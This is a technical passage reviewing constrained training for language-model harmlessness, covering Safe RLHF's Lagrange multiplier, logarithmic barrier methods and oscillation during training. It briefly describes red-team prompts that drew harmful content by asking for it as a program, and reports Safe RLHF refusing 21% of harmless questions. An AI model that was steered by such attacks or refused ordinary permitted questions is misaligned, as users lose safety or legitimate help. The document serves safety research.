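The papers don't discuss it, but this formula limits how strongly training can discourage harm, because the first part of the score can only approach −c however large λ gets. In the two-reply example with β = 1, the conference version could never push the risky reply below about 12%, so it would miss the 10% limit and λ would rise forever. With β = 0.1, a λ of about 1.25 is enough to meet the limit. A developer who wants a strong KL penalty should check that the limit is reachable before using the formula.

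Each policy update also includes the supervised loss on the Alpaca instruction data, weighted by its own coefficient γ. This term keeps the model's outputs close to the example responses and is not divided by 1 + λ.

### How fast the multiplier moves

After updating the policy, training updates λ. The moving average that supplies J_C is less noisy than a single batch but lags behind the current policy. The update is

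ln λ ← ln λ + α·λ·J_C,

where α is the step size. The extra factor of λ on the right comes from the chain rule, since the derivative of λ·J_C with respect to ln λ is λ·J_C.

That factor makes λ adjust much faster when it is already large. In the later rounds, α is 0.04. If a policy's average cost is 2 above the limit and λ is 0.1, the exponent is 0.04 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.008, and λ rises to 0.1008. If λ is 1 instead, the exponent is 0.08, and λ rises to 1.083. The second increase is about a hundred times as large for the same violation. Under the plain rule, λ ← λ + η·J_C with η = 0.04, both increases would be 0.08.

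If the violation stayed at 2, λ would take about 114 updates to rise from 0.1 to 1, compared with 12 under the plain rule. From 1, it would pass 2 after seven updates and 60 after fourteen, when the plain rule would have reached only 2.12. In practice, the policy should respond long before that and reduce the violation. But if something prevents it from responding, such as a limit it can't meet, λ will keep growing, much faster than under the plain rule. Capping λ is an easy safeguard against this.

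The rule also lowers λ by smaller and smaller amounts while the policy is under the limit, and λ never reaches zero, even when the limit no longer affects the best policy and the right weight is zero. After a long safe stretch, λ may be so small that it rises slowly in response to a new violation. The starting value therefore still matters, at least in short runs, even though training adjusts the weight.

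### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B in three rounds, starting each later round from the previous round's model. They changed several settings between rounds.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit d | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiplier step size α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Supervised-loss coefficient γ | 8 | 2 | 1 |
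| Passes through the prompts | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| New red-team prompts | 0 | 464 | 636 |

Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Evaluators also compared pairs of models on the same prompts, and Dai and colleagues converted the results to Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. With human evaluators, the final model scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, the gains were 245 and 268 points. On the usual Elo scale, the human figures mean that people would prefer the final model's reply about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

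The order of the gains is consistent with an adaptive weight. According to the cost model, the first two rounds mainly made responses safer. The third mostly raised their reward while keeping them largely harmless. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the multiplier, which decreases once a model is safe enough.

Dai and colleagues publish a curve of λ only for the first round, and they cite it to show that λ is smaller once the policy meets the limit. The curve covers about 300 steps, and its λ axis runs from 0 to 6. The axis for average cost extends down to −6, so average cost seems to have fallen well below its limit of 0. The update rule could explain part of this. With the first-round α of 0.01 and an average cost 5 below the limit, λ would take about 100 updates to fall from 1 to 0.17, and it would keep pushing costs down during those updates.

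### What else changed between rounds

The impressive fall from 53.08% to 2.45% reflects the whole training pipeline, not just the adaptive multiplier. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model by hand (red-teaming) and added the prompts that succeeded to the training set. One attack got harmful content by asking for the answer as a computer program, and another asked for the advantages of restricting access to education. Training on such prompts probably helps a model handle similar ones, whatever rule sets the weight on harm. The evaluation prompts included a tenth of those from each red-teaming phase.

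In each round, the researchers also retrained the reward and cost models on about 30,000 newly labelled pairs of responses. Both responses were unsafe in 44% of pairs in the first round but only 6% by the third, so the later models learned from quite different data. The smaller γ gave the Alpaca examples less weight in training, which may account for some of the gain in helpfulness.

Dai and colleagues also chose when to stop training. They compared checkpoints within each run, using human evaluation on a small test set and scorers trained on data from all rounds, and kept one that was trained enough without being over-optimised. They did the same for every method, which is fair. As a result, though, the published models show the multiplier at a well-chosen point in training rather than where it would have ended up without human intervention.

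Two side experiments on first-round data give some indication of how much the other components contributed. An ordinary RLHF model, trained on a single overall preference, became much more helpful but improved far less in harmlessness than Safe RLHF. This comparison changes both the labels and the weight rule, so it can't separate their effects. In the other experiment, the researchers kept Safe RLHF but took the costs from a plain safety classifier, and harmlessness again improved much less. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from the cost model. Only the comparison with seven fixed weights directly tests the effect of adapting the weight.

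The full procedure was expensive for a seven-billion-parameter model. Each round took about three weeks of labelling and checking and 10 to 20 hours of training. Dai and colleagues put the costs at around $70,000 for annotation and $120,000 for training equipment. Repeating the three rounds with a fixed penalty would have isolated the multiplier's effect, but nobody did this, probably because of the cost.

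### Holding rewards near their useful range

Moskovitz and colleagues worked on a smaller scale, so they could run more controlled comparisons. They were concerned with over-optimisation, in which training pushes a reward so high that the text gets worse. They call the score where this starts the proxy point.

They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. One reward, METEOR, measures how closely a reply matches the wording of the real one. The other, an intent classifier, checks whether the reply has the same purpose, such as asking a question or giving information. They averaged six other measures of word overlap and variety as a substitute for human ratings. When they trained on either reward alone, this average first rose and then fell.

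Two rewards are harder to handle together, because raising one also changes the other. The researchers therefore fitted a surface that predicted the evaluation score from both rewards. Its highest point gave proxy points of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, which worked better as thresholds than points found for each reward separately.

The next step was to give each reward its own multiplier, with the proxy point as the threshold. They tried three versions:

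- **Floor:** stay as close as possible to the original model while each reward reaches at least its proxy point.
- **Target:** stay as close as possible to the original model while each reward equals its proxy point. A multiplier can become negative here and push a reward back down.
- **Ceiling:** maximise the rewards while keeping each one at or below its proxy point.

Moskovitz and colleagues keep the multipliers from growing without bound by passing each through a squashing function, which limits its effect to between 0 and 1, or between −1 and 1 in the target version. For a single constraint in the 0-to-1 case, the policy update is the same as in Safe RLHF, because the share λ/(1 + λ) that Dai and colleagues give to cost is the sigmoid of ln λ, the number they store. But in Safe RLHF the stored number changes faster as λ grows, while in Moskovitz and colleagues' method the sigmoid slows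 it down at both extremes. This prevents a runaway, but a multiplier at either extreme can get stuck there for a while. Moskovitz and colleagues saw this happen when the optimiser had high momentum, so they reduced the momentum. They also measured violations from the rewards received rather than from the learned value estimates, which were unreliable early in training.

Over five random seeds, the floor and target versions achieved the best evaluation scores, with the target version slightly ahead by the end. The ceiling version did less well, which the researchers attributed to oscillating multipliers. The baseline was PPO with fixed weights, the best of ten trial runs. Finding the proxy points also took ten runs, so both approaches were tuned equally. Moving the thresholds 10% up or down made the results worse.

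The adaptive weights also depended less on the length of training. When the researchers trained for three times as long as planned, the target version held up better than the fixed weights, although one of its three runs became unstable after about twice the planned length.

These experiments support the claim that multipliers can steer a language model to chosen scores, and that this can work better than a tuned weighted sum. They are weaker evidence about harmlessness, because neither reward measured harm and the two best versions minimised the distance from the original model instead of maximising helpfulness. The version closest to the harmlessness problem, with an objective to maximise and an upper limit to stay under, performed poorly. That result may not carry over to harmlessness, though, because this version had to maximise the same rewards that it had to keep under the limit.

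Choosing the thresholds required access to the true objective, which in practice means human ratings. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the expense with a search that adjusts the thresholds during a single run, twice as long as a normal one. The search performed well with two rewards, and with three it beat fixed-weight PPO while using a third as many training steps in total, counting the runs used to tune PPO's weights.

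Moskovitz and colleagues add a theoretical reason to prefer an adaptive multiplier. Even if a developer knew the optimal multipliers, fixing them from the start might not lead training to the constrained optimum. In the two-reply example without a KL penalty, both replies score the same at the optimal weight of 1, so training leaves a policy that starts at an even split where it is, still violating the limit. An adaptive multiplier would rise above 1 and push the policy towards the limit. A KL penalty removes this problem, at least in the idealised case. Dai and colleagues used one, so the problem probably explains little of their method's advantage over fixed weights.

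### Later replications and extensions

*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) reran Safe RLHF on three newer models as a baseline for its own method, which trains models towards and away from each preference, then adds the differences in their parameters to a base model. It also tested Reward Soup, which trains one model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness and averages their parameters. Neither alternative to Safe RLHF has a limit or a multiplier. GPT-4o scored the replies, and the scores below list helpfulness first, then harmlessness.

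| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 5.36 / 7.48 | 5.94 / 8.44 | 3.40 / 8.47 |
| Reward Soup | 5.55 / 8.65 | 5.81 / 8.60 | 4.90 / 8.70 |
| Preference Vector | 5.64 / 7.89 | 6.09 / 8.04 | 4.97 / 7.36 |

On the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, Safe RLHF did well on both helpfulness and harmlessness. On Mistral it was about as harmless as Reward Soup but far less helpful. This shouldn't happen if the multiplier reliably finds the right balance for each new model. It happened possibly because α, the starting λ and the limit still need tuning for each model. If so, the method replaces one number to tune with several. In a small test of 100 questions, human judges also ranked Safe RLHF last of four methods for helpfulness and second for harmlessness. On the larger Llama model it refused 21% of harmless factual questions, compared with 10% for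 the preference vectors. Training took 19 hours on eight H100 processors, compared with 31 for Reward Soup and four for the preference vectors.

The approach of Moskovitz and colleagues drew a different criticism from Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), whose lead author also led Safe RLHF. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, they argue that the approach keeps the policy needlessly close to the original model. They see the danger in unfamiliar text, not in high scores as such. Their reward model agreed with a stronger reference scorer on 75.9% of comparisons when responses resembled its training data, but on only 58.1% when they didn't. A threshold on the score doesn't separate responses that resemble the training data from those that don't.

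Most later work has kept the limit and changed other parts of the method. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that handle images, and reports a better balance between helpfulness and safety than training on either preference alone. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* lists successors including HC-RLHF, which requires high confidence that the policy meets the limit; RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs; and SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. Other researchers solve for the multiplier before training the policy.

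Researchers have also had to adapt the multiplier to a newer training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four responses have equal rewards, but two have cost 0 and two have cost 1. Their combined scores (reward minus λ times cost) differ by λ, but GRPO rescales them to +1 and −1 whether λ is 0.1 or 10, so the size of the multiplier has no effect here.

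*Safety as a Budget* (2026) identifies this cancellation in models that handle images and text. It also finds that an off-the-shelf harm scorer can be wrong about the average level of harm, in which case the scorer's bias determines whether λ rises or falls. To fix both problems, it corrects the scorer with a few hundred labelled responses and applies the multiplier where the rescaling can't remove it. With both changes, 4.8% of responses to held-out prompts were harmful, compared with 8.9% under standard GRPO, and the rate was lower in every seed. *SafeDojo* likewise rescales reward and cost separately before applying the multiplier, so λ keeps its effect.

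## The case for a logarithmic barrier

A Lagrange multiplier rises only while the policy is over the limit, so it corrects violations after they have begun. With a logarithmic barrier, the weight on harm grows as the remaining margin shrinks, so it is already high when the policy reaches the limit. As with a multiplier, the developer sets a limit instead of a weight, but training has no second learning loop with its own step size to tune.

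Two methods apply barriers to language models. Dhillon and colleagues use a relaxed barrier in L3M (Lagrange Large Language Model), which can start from a model that breaks the limit. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a strict barrier in ZO-LBPG, which must start from a model that already meets the limit. They prove that, under certain assumptions, every policy tried during training will very probably meet the limit too.

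### How the margin sets the weight

The barrier term μ log(m) gives harm a weight of μ/m, where m is the margin, so halving the margin doubles the weight.

In the two-reply example, the margin is 0.2 − 2p, where p is the probability of the risky reply, and the limit allows p to be at most 0.10. With μ = 0.1, the barrier's weight is 1 at p = 0.05, 5 at p = 0.09 and 50 at p = 0.099. Holding the policy at the limit takes a weight of 2.10, which the barrier's weight passes before p reaches 0.08. A multiplier starting at 1 would fall as p rose toward 0.10, because the policy would still be under the limit, and would start to rise only after p passed 0.10.

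The policy settles where ln(p/(1 − p)) = 2 − 2w, with w = μ/(0.2 − 2p). Solving this numerically gives:

| μ | Probability of the risky reply | Margin | Weight on harm | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.199 | 5.02 | 0.0006 |
| 0.1 | 0.078 | 0.045 | 2.24 | 0.155 |
| 0.01 | 0.098 | 0.0047 | 2.11 | 0.195 |
| 0.001 | 0.0998 | 0.0005 | 2.10 | 0.200 |

With μ = 1, the policy gives up almost all the available reward, much as it does with a fixed penalty of 5. As μ shrinks, the policy approaches the limit from the safe side and the weight approaches λ*.

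In a convex problem, using a barrier lowers the objective (reward minus KL penalty) by at most μ. Suppose the barrier policy settles at margin m and weight w = μ/m. If w were held constant, the same policy would maximise the objective plus w times the margin, because the gradients are the same. The best policy within the limit has a margin of at least zero, so its objective can exceed the barrier policy's by at most w·m, which is μ. In the example, μ = 0.1 lowers the objective by 0.097. With several constraints, the bound is μ times the number of constraints.

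This is an advantage over a fixed penalty, because a developer who doesn't know λ* can't tell how much a penalty of 5 will reduce the reward, but can use μ to calculate the most that a barrier will reduce it. However, the bound assumes that training finds the best policy, and it doesn't carry over to a problem that is non-convex in the network's parameters.

### Why μ falls gradually

A smaller μ gives up less reward, but starting with a tiny one confines the barrier's effect to a very thin layer near the limit. With μ = 10⁻⁶, the weight is 0.00001 at p = 0.05 and doesn't reach 2.10 until the margin is about 0.0000005. Until then the policy trains almost as if there were no limit, and an ordinary step would carry it straight through the layer.

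Where the policy settles, the second derivative of the barrier term with respect to p is −4w²/μ, which is about −200 for μ = 0.1 and −1,780 for μ = 0.01. Gradient ascent oscillates when its step size is too large for the curvature, so the step size has to shrink roughly in proportion to μ.

The usual remedy comes from interior-point methods, classical algorithms that approach the constrained optimum from inside the feasible region. They solve the problem for a large μ, then repeatedly reduce μ and solve it again from the previous solution. Each solution is a good starting point for the next, as p = 0.078 is for reaching 0.098 in the table.

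Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that interior-point methods are highly efficient on problems such as linear programming. On these problems, the algorithm can use second derivatives and a barrier designed for the known constraints. It can use neither when it can only learn about a constraint from noisy measurements, as with a language model's average harm. The later methods therefore keep the logarithm but take ordinary gradient steps.

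### L3M's relaxed barrier

L3M's barrier follows the logarithm down to a small margin s and continues as a straight line from there:

- if m ≥ s, the added term is μ log(m);
- if m < s, it is μ log(s) − μ + (μ/s)·m.

At m = s the two pieces have the same value and slope. Dhillon and colleagues set s = μ², which makes the slope of the line 1/μ. As μ shrinks, the function approaches an ideal barrier, which is zero inside the limit and infinite outside it.

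For a policy that exceeds the limit by v, the margin is −v and the added term is −v/μ plus a constant. Beyond the limit, L3M is therefore a linear penalty with weight 1/μ. This lets it start from an infeasible policy, but it does not guarantee a feasible result, because a large enough gain in the main objective can outweigh any finite penalty. In the two-reply example, the best policy falls within the limit once 1/μ exceeds 2.10, or μ is below about 0.48.

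L3M takes a single gradient step at each value of μ, rather than solving the problem fully, and then reduces μ slightly. Over one pass through 340,000 training conversations, or about 5,300 batches of 64, μ falls exponentially from 1 to 10⁻⁶, halving roughly every 270 batches. Dhillon and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees convergence in this setting. The proof they cite covers a much simpler case, in which each variable has to stay between fixed bounds.

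In the two-reply example, this schedule would push p well inside the limit and then let it rise again, if training used the same KL penalty and reached the best policy at each μ. The margin there is never more than 0.2, so while μ is above 0.45 every policy lies on the straight part, and the barrier is simply a fixed penalty of 1/μ. The best p is 0.50 at μ = 1, 0.12 at μ = 0.5 and about 0.03 at μ = 0.37. As μ falls further, the best policy lies on the curved part, and p rises back towards 0.10.

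By the end of training, L3M behaves almost like a rectified penalty. With μ = 10⁻⁶, a policy with a margin of 0.01 gets a weight of 0.0001, compared with a million for a policy over the limit.

The margin in the denominator of the barrier's weight is an exponential moving average over batches, with a smoothing factor of 0.1, because a single batch gives a noisy estimate. This averaging helps keep the weight from damaging the model. If 0.1 is the share given to the newest batch, the average takes about seven updates to reflect half of a sudden change. The weight therefore depends a little on recent batches, although far less than a multiplier does.

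At each step, L3M also chooses at random, with equal probability, whether to improve the task objective or enforce the constraints, so it never adds the two gradients together. Training clips whichever gradient it uses to a length of at most 1, which limits the effect of even a weight of a million. Near the limit and beyond it, the clipping threshold probably matters more than the formula for the weight.

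### Complementary slackness by design

Dhillon and colleagues say that L3M satisfies complementary slackness "by design", and they credit this property for L3M's lower task loss than a learned multiplier in their comparison.

The claim is nearly true inside the limit, because the weight times the margin is never more than μ. But this holds for every feasible policy, including bad ones. For example, with μ = 0.01 and p = 0.01, the margin is 0.18, the weight is 0.056 and their product is 0.01, but the average reward is only 0.02, a tenth of what the limit allows.

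The claim fails outside the limit. A policy that exceeds the limit by 0.1 has a product of −10 when μ = 0.01, and the product becomes more negative as μ falls. The weight is also wrong exactly at the limit, where it is 1/μ = 100 instead of 2.10. It is correct only when the policy has settled at a margin of about μ/λ*.

Under the standard of Usmanova and colleagues, a policy is an approximate solution if it is feasible, weight times margin is at most a small ε, and the gradient of the objective nearly cancels the weighted gradient of the constraint. Inside the limit, a barrier with μ ≤ ε automatically meets the second condition, but training still has to make the gradients nearly cancel. In effect, a barrier method searches for the right margin rather than for the right λ, as a multiplier method does. The barrier's advantage is that its weight can't lag far behind the policy.

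Dhillon and colleagues trained ten models, each required to keep its average response length within a given range. All ten succeeded, even with ranges only 12.5 tokens wide, and their task loss was between 0.804 and 0.811, close to the 0.805 for ordinary fine-tuning.

Without a constraint, responses averaged 121.6 tokens. A model restricted to between 50 and 75 tokens averaged 64.4, although it should have settled near 75 if the task favoured the unconstrained length. Seven of the ten models ended within two tokens of the middle of their range, where two equal barriers balance if length doesn't affect task performance. The barriers may have pushed these models to the middle early on, when μ was large, and nothing pushed them back. This did almost no harm here, but it could do more when the constraint conflicts with helpfulness.

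### The same barrier on simulated robots

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue most directly from timing in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*. They say the Lagrangian method corrects violations after they happen, while their own method, PCPO, penalizes the policy before it violates the limit. PCPO uses the same barrier function as L3M, with μ written as 1/τ.

They depict the Lagrangian penalty a little unfairly, drawing it as zero whenever the policy is within the limit. That describes a rectified penalty. A multiplier that rose during an earlier violation continues to penalize harm after the policy returns within the limit, but it doesn't respond to how close the policy is to the limit now.

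PCPO also adds a bonus for exploring near the limit. The bonus grows with the size of an action's estimated effect on cost divided by the remaining margin, and a gate switches it off far from the limit. As written, the formula uses the absolute value of the effect, so an action that raises cost gets the same bonus as one that lowers it by the same amount. The bonus also adds a term to the bound on how far PCPO can be from the optimum that doesn't shrink as μ does.

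Yang and colleagues tested PCPO only on simulated robots. Four robots had to run while keeping a cost for speeding within a limit, and two had to move in circles without crossing a boundary. The table gives the average cost in the running tasks, over six random seeds, for PCPO, IPO (an older barrier method), and TRPOLag (a multiplier method).

| Robot | Limit | PCPO | IPO (barrier) | TRPOLag (multiplier) |
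|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 239 | 247 | 259 |
| Walker | 333 | 313 | 344 | 295 |
| Ant | 465 | 449 | 505 | 467 |
| HalfCheetah | 450 | 432 | 476 | 515 |

PCPO met the limit in all four tasks and earned more reward than TRPOLag in each, although TRPOLag's results varied widely between seeds. IPO exceeded the limit in three of the four tasks, so adding a barrier was not enough by itself to meet the limit.

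The paper also includes a proposition that PCPO's total violation is smaller than a Lagrangian method's by an amount that grows without bound. This can't be true in general, because both totals are zero if the limit is so loose that neither method ever breaks it.

### Strict barriers and safe steps

A strict barrier keeps the logarithm all the way to the limit, where it falls to minus infinity. In theory, a policy that climbs the objective smoothly cannot cross the limit. Real training takes discrete steps, however, and a step can carry the policy past it.

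In the two-reply example with μ = 0.01 and p = 0.09, the weight is only 0.5, so the policy is still moving towards the limit. One step of gradient ascent on p, with a step size of 0.01, takes p to 0.123, where the barrier is undefined and training can't continue. A rule that no step may use up more than half the margin would have stopped p at 0.095.

Usmanova and colleagues built their method, LB-SGD, on this rule. They designed it for tasks where even one bad trial does damage, such as tuning a machine without overheating it. The method requires a known safe starting point and known bounds on how sharply the objective and the constraints can curve. It estimates the margin from noisy measurements and takes a step short enough to leave at least half of that margin. An error in this estimate distorts the weight more when the margin is small, so the method needs more measurements as it nears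 the limit.

Ni and Kamgarpour (2023) adapted LB-SGD to reinforcement learning in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*. They proved that, with high probability, every policy during training meets the limit and the last one is close to optimal. Their method needs on the order of ε⁻⁶ samples to come within ε of the optimum, while a comparable multiplier method that meets the limit only on average over training needs on the order of ε⁻⁴. Ignoring constants, their method therefore needs 100 times as many samples for ε = 0.1.

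In a small gridworld test, LB-SGD, IPO and a primal-dual method all stayed within the limit throughout. IPO and the primal-dual method needed hand-tuned step sizes to do so, while LB-SGD computed its step sizes from the samples. The safety of a strict barrier method therefore depends as much on the step rule as on the logarithm.

### How ZO-LBPG stays within the limit

Chen and colleagues adapted this approach to human feedback. Their method, ZO-LBPG, learns directly from people's judgements, without a reward or cost model. It estimates gradients by making small random changes to the model's parameters and asking people to compare responses from before and after each change. Because people see the altered models' responses, Chen and colleagues require those models to meet the limit too.

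The starting model must have a positive margin. Chen and colleagues suggest that a supervised fine-tuned model may qualify, but many won't. In the tests of Rectified Policy Optimization, for example, Alpaca-7B had an average cost of 6.24 against a limit of zero, so it would need other safety training first.

At each step, the method first measures the margin. Several evaluators judge whether each sampled response is acceptable, and the method converts their level of agreement into a score. If 60% find a response acceptable, the usual model of human choice puts it ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 inside the limit. The method averages these scores and subtracts an allowance for error to get a lower confidence bound, m_low, which is very probably no larger than the true margin. The barrier's weight is μ/m_low, so greater uncertainty about harm raises the weight and makes training more cautious.

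To estimate the gradients, the method then generates each pair of responses from the same random seed, so the two are identical until the first token on which the original and altered models differ. This removes much of the noise from the comparison.

Finally, the method limits the length of the update. Let b be an upper bound on how fast the margin can change in the direction of the update, and M a bound on its curvature. A move of length u reduces the margin by at most b·u + M·u²/2. ZO-LBPG requires

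u ≤ m_low / (√(M·m_low) + 2b),

and substituting this value shows that the loss is never more than m_low/2. With M = 1, b = 0.5 and m_low = 0.1, the longest permitted move is 0.076, and it can use up at most 0.041 of the margin. With m_low = 0.01, the longest move is 0.0091 and the most it can use up is 0.0046. A second cap on the step size ensures that the barrier objective improves, and it tightens even faster near the limit.

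Even if each step can at most halve the margin, many steps could still shrink it towards zero. The proof rules this out by showing that the barrier outweighs everything else close enough to the limit. With one constraint, a step can't reduce the margin once it is below a threshold proportional to μ. A step from just above the threshold can at most halve the margin, so the margin never falls below half the threshold. This floor is μ times a constant c, which is at most 1/12.

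### What the safety theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − Tδ, every policy over T steps keeps a margin of at least cμ, and every altered policy keeps at least half of that. Here δ is the probability that the estimates at one step are outside their error allowances. The limit applies to average harm, so individual responses can be harmful even when the guarantee holds.

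Besides a feasible start, the theorem requires that small parameter changes have bounded effects on the policy's probabilities, that μ and the random changes are small enough, and that every step uses enough samples to make the estimates accurate. It also assumes that evaluators' answers follow a known formula. If people disagree about a response for reasons unrelated to how close it is to the limit, the estimated margin can be wrong by more than the allowance.

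The least familiar condition is that, whenever the policy is near the limit, some direction in parameter space increases the margin at no less than a fixed rate. Ni and Kamgarpour show that without this condition, the policy can come within a distance of order exp(−1/μ) of the limit, which is about 0.00005 for μ = 0.1 and about 10⁻⁴⁴ for μ = 0.01. Such a margin is too small to measure with any realistic number of samples. The condition is difficult to check for a large network.

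ZO-LBPG's guarantee also requires on the order of ε⁻⁸ human judgements to come within ε of the optimum, so halving the error takes about 256 times as many.

The theorem doesn't cover the paper's own language-model test, because neither the error allowances nor the curvature bound used there was proven to hold. Chen and colleagues made sensible choices for both, taking the allowances from the measured spread of the samples and setting the curvature bound at five times the largest value they had measured. Only eight parameters were trainable in the test, and every estimated margin stayed positive.

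The theorem's formula would have been unusable at this scale. Scores in the test ranged from 0 to 5, and each step used 1,024 responses to estimate the margin. With those values, the sampling part of the allowance alone is about 14. The starting margin was only 0.89, so the lower confidence bound would have been negative and no training step would have been possible. The test also used δ = 0.1 over 300 steps, so Tδ = 30 and the theorem's probability bound is vacuous.

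## Oscillation and unsafe policies during training

A policy trained with a Lagrange multiplier can cross the harm limit several times before settling there. Since the multiplier λ is a running total of past violations, it rises while the policy is over the limit and peaks when the policy gets back under it. The pressure against harm is therefore strongest just when the policy has become safe. The policy keeps getting more cautious while λ starts to fall, and by the time the policy drifts back to the limit, λ may be too low to hold it there.

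Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the usual multiplier update is a form of integral control, which responds to accumulated error. When an integral controller oscillates, its output lags the error by a quarter of a cycle. They found this lag between cost and λ while training a simulated four-legged robot. In most of the tasks they tried from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot problems, the cost either oscillated or overshot and settled slowly.

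### The overshoot in the two-reply example

Suppose training adjusts the log-odds of the risky reply, θ = ln(p/(1 − p)), with step size a, and then adjusts λ with step size η:

θ ← θ + a·p(1 − p)·(2 − 2λ − βθ)

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(2p − 0.2))

In the first rule, 2 is the risky reply's advantage in reward, 2λ is the penalty for its extra cost, and βθ is the KL penalty's pull towards an even split. The factor p(1 − p) is the rate at which p changes with θ. With β = 1, both updates are zero at the constrained optimum, where p = 0.10 and λ = 2.10.

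Now set both step sizes to 0.1, and suppose the policy has just come down to the limit with λ at 2.60, which is 0.50 too high. Following the two rules numerically gives:

| Updates since reaching the limit | Probability of the risky reply | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 2.60 |
| 85 | 0.073 | 2.27 |
| 200 | 0.100 | 1.87 |
| 270 | 0.116 | 2.02 |

For the first 85 updates the policy gets more cautious, although it is already within the limit and λ is falling. After 200 updates it is back at the limit, but λ is now below 2.10, so the policy then exceeds it.

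Close to the optimum, the rules simplify. Write x for the error in θ and y for the error in λ. Since p(1 − p) is 0.09 there, each update changes x by −0.09a·(βx + 2y) and y by 0.18η·x. If the steps are small enough to treat time as continuous, the errors grow or shrink as e^(st), where

s² + 0.09aβ·s + 0.0324aη = 0.

This is the equation of a damped spring. The last term is the stiffness, which pulls the policy back to the limit, and the middle term is the damping. The policy approaches the limit without oscillating only if the roots are real, which requires (0.09aβ)² ≥ 4 × 0.0324aη, or

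η ≤ β²a/16.

With β = 1, the approach starts to oscillate once the multiplier's step exceeds about 1/16 of the policy's. The 0.09 cancels out, so this threshold does not depend on the limit. Stooke and colleagues credit the general result to Platt and Barr, who showed in 1988 that gradient updates with a multiplier behave as a damped oscillator.

### Damping and delay

In this example only the KL penalty damps the swings, so without it they don't shrink at all. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1, the value Dai and colleagues list for Safe RLHF, lowers the threshold from 1/16 to 1/1,600. With both step sizes at 0.1, a full swing takes roughly 350 updates at either β. Each swing is about a fifth the size of the one before at β = 1, and about 85% at β = 0.1.

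The oscillations can even grow. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* analyzes a problem with no KL term, in which the objective is a product of the policy's variables and the multiplier's. If the policy and the multiplier update simultaneously from their old values, every step increases the distance from the solution, and only the average over all the updates converges. When the step size times the strength of the coupling is 0.1, the distance doubles about every 140 updates.

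According to the paper, ordinary primal-dual training may fail to converge even with a KL penalty. The two-reply example converges if the steps are small, so this warning seems too pessimistic for simple cases. The problem is more serious for recipes that drop the KL penalty.

Delay reduces the damping. Safe RLHF's moving average of the cost reflects a slightly older policy. If λ responds to the cost from T updates ago, the damping term falls from 0.09aβ to roughly 0.09aβ − 0.0324aηT. With both step sizes at 0.1 and β = 1, a lag of ten updates removes about a third of the damping. With β = 0.1 instead, a lag of three updates removes all of it, and the swings start to grow. A moving average that gives the newest batch a weight of 0.1 already lags by about nine updates.

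Safe RLHF differs from the plain rule in two other ways, which partly cancel. Its λ changes at a speed proportional to λ², so it changes 25 times as fast at λ = 5 as at λ = 1. But its policy update is divided by 1 + λ, which makes the update less sensitive to λ as λ grows. Together, these effects make the stiffness in the two-reply example only about 2.8 times as large at λ = 5 as at λ = 1.

### Slow and fast multipliers

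A developer could avoid oscillation by keeping η below the threshold, but the policy would then stay over the limit for longer. With a = 0.1 and β = 1, the threshold is η = 0.00625. If λ starts at zero and p at 0.5, λ has to pass 2.10 before the policy can reach the limit, which takes more than 200 updates. Convergence proofs for multiplier methods assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy, and Stooke and colleagues object that training may then go through many violating policies before the penalty takes full effect.

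Updating the multiplier faster makes the swings shorter and, for a given error in λ, shallower. Quadrupling η roughly halves both the length of a swing and its effect on cost. In Stooke and colleagues' robot experiments, the cost oscillations got shorter and smaller as the multiplier's step increased, and eventually disappeared, but the reward fell too. With a step 100 times their moderate setting, λ jumped between its extremes, and the robot could no longer learn steadily from the reward.

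*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the same trade-off, in which a slow multiplier permits violations and an aggressive one makes the policy too conservative. A single run can also alternate between violations and excessive caution. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this cycle to the multiplier's delay, and adds that the oscillation gets worse when a neural network replaces the single λ to give each situation its own weight.

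Most of this evidence comes from robots, but *Safe RLHF-V* reports a similar pattern in a model that handles images and text. The starting model exceeded the cost limit, so λ rose quickly to its cap and stayed there while unsafe responses became rarer. Then λ, reward and cost all oscillated, with the cost near the limit. Finally reward and cost settled and λ fell to zero, so the oscillation was temporary, at least in that run. The final multiplier of zero suggests that the limit no longer constrained the policy, which makes settling easier.

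### Chatter in a rectified penalty

A rectified penalty depends only on the current violation, so it doesn't accumulate over past violations and stay high after the policy is back within the limit. But under Pandit and colleagues' on-off rule, training optimizes the policy for reward alone until it crosses the limit, and then the penalty pushes it back.

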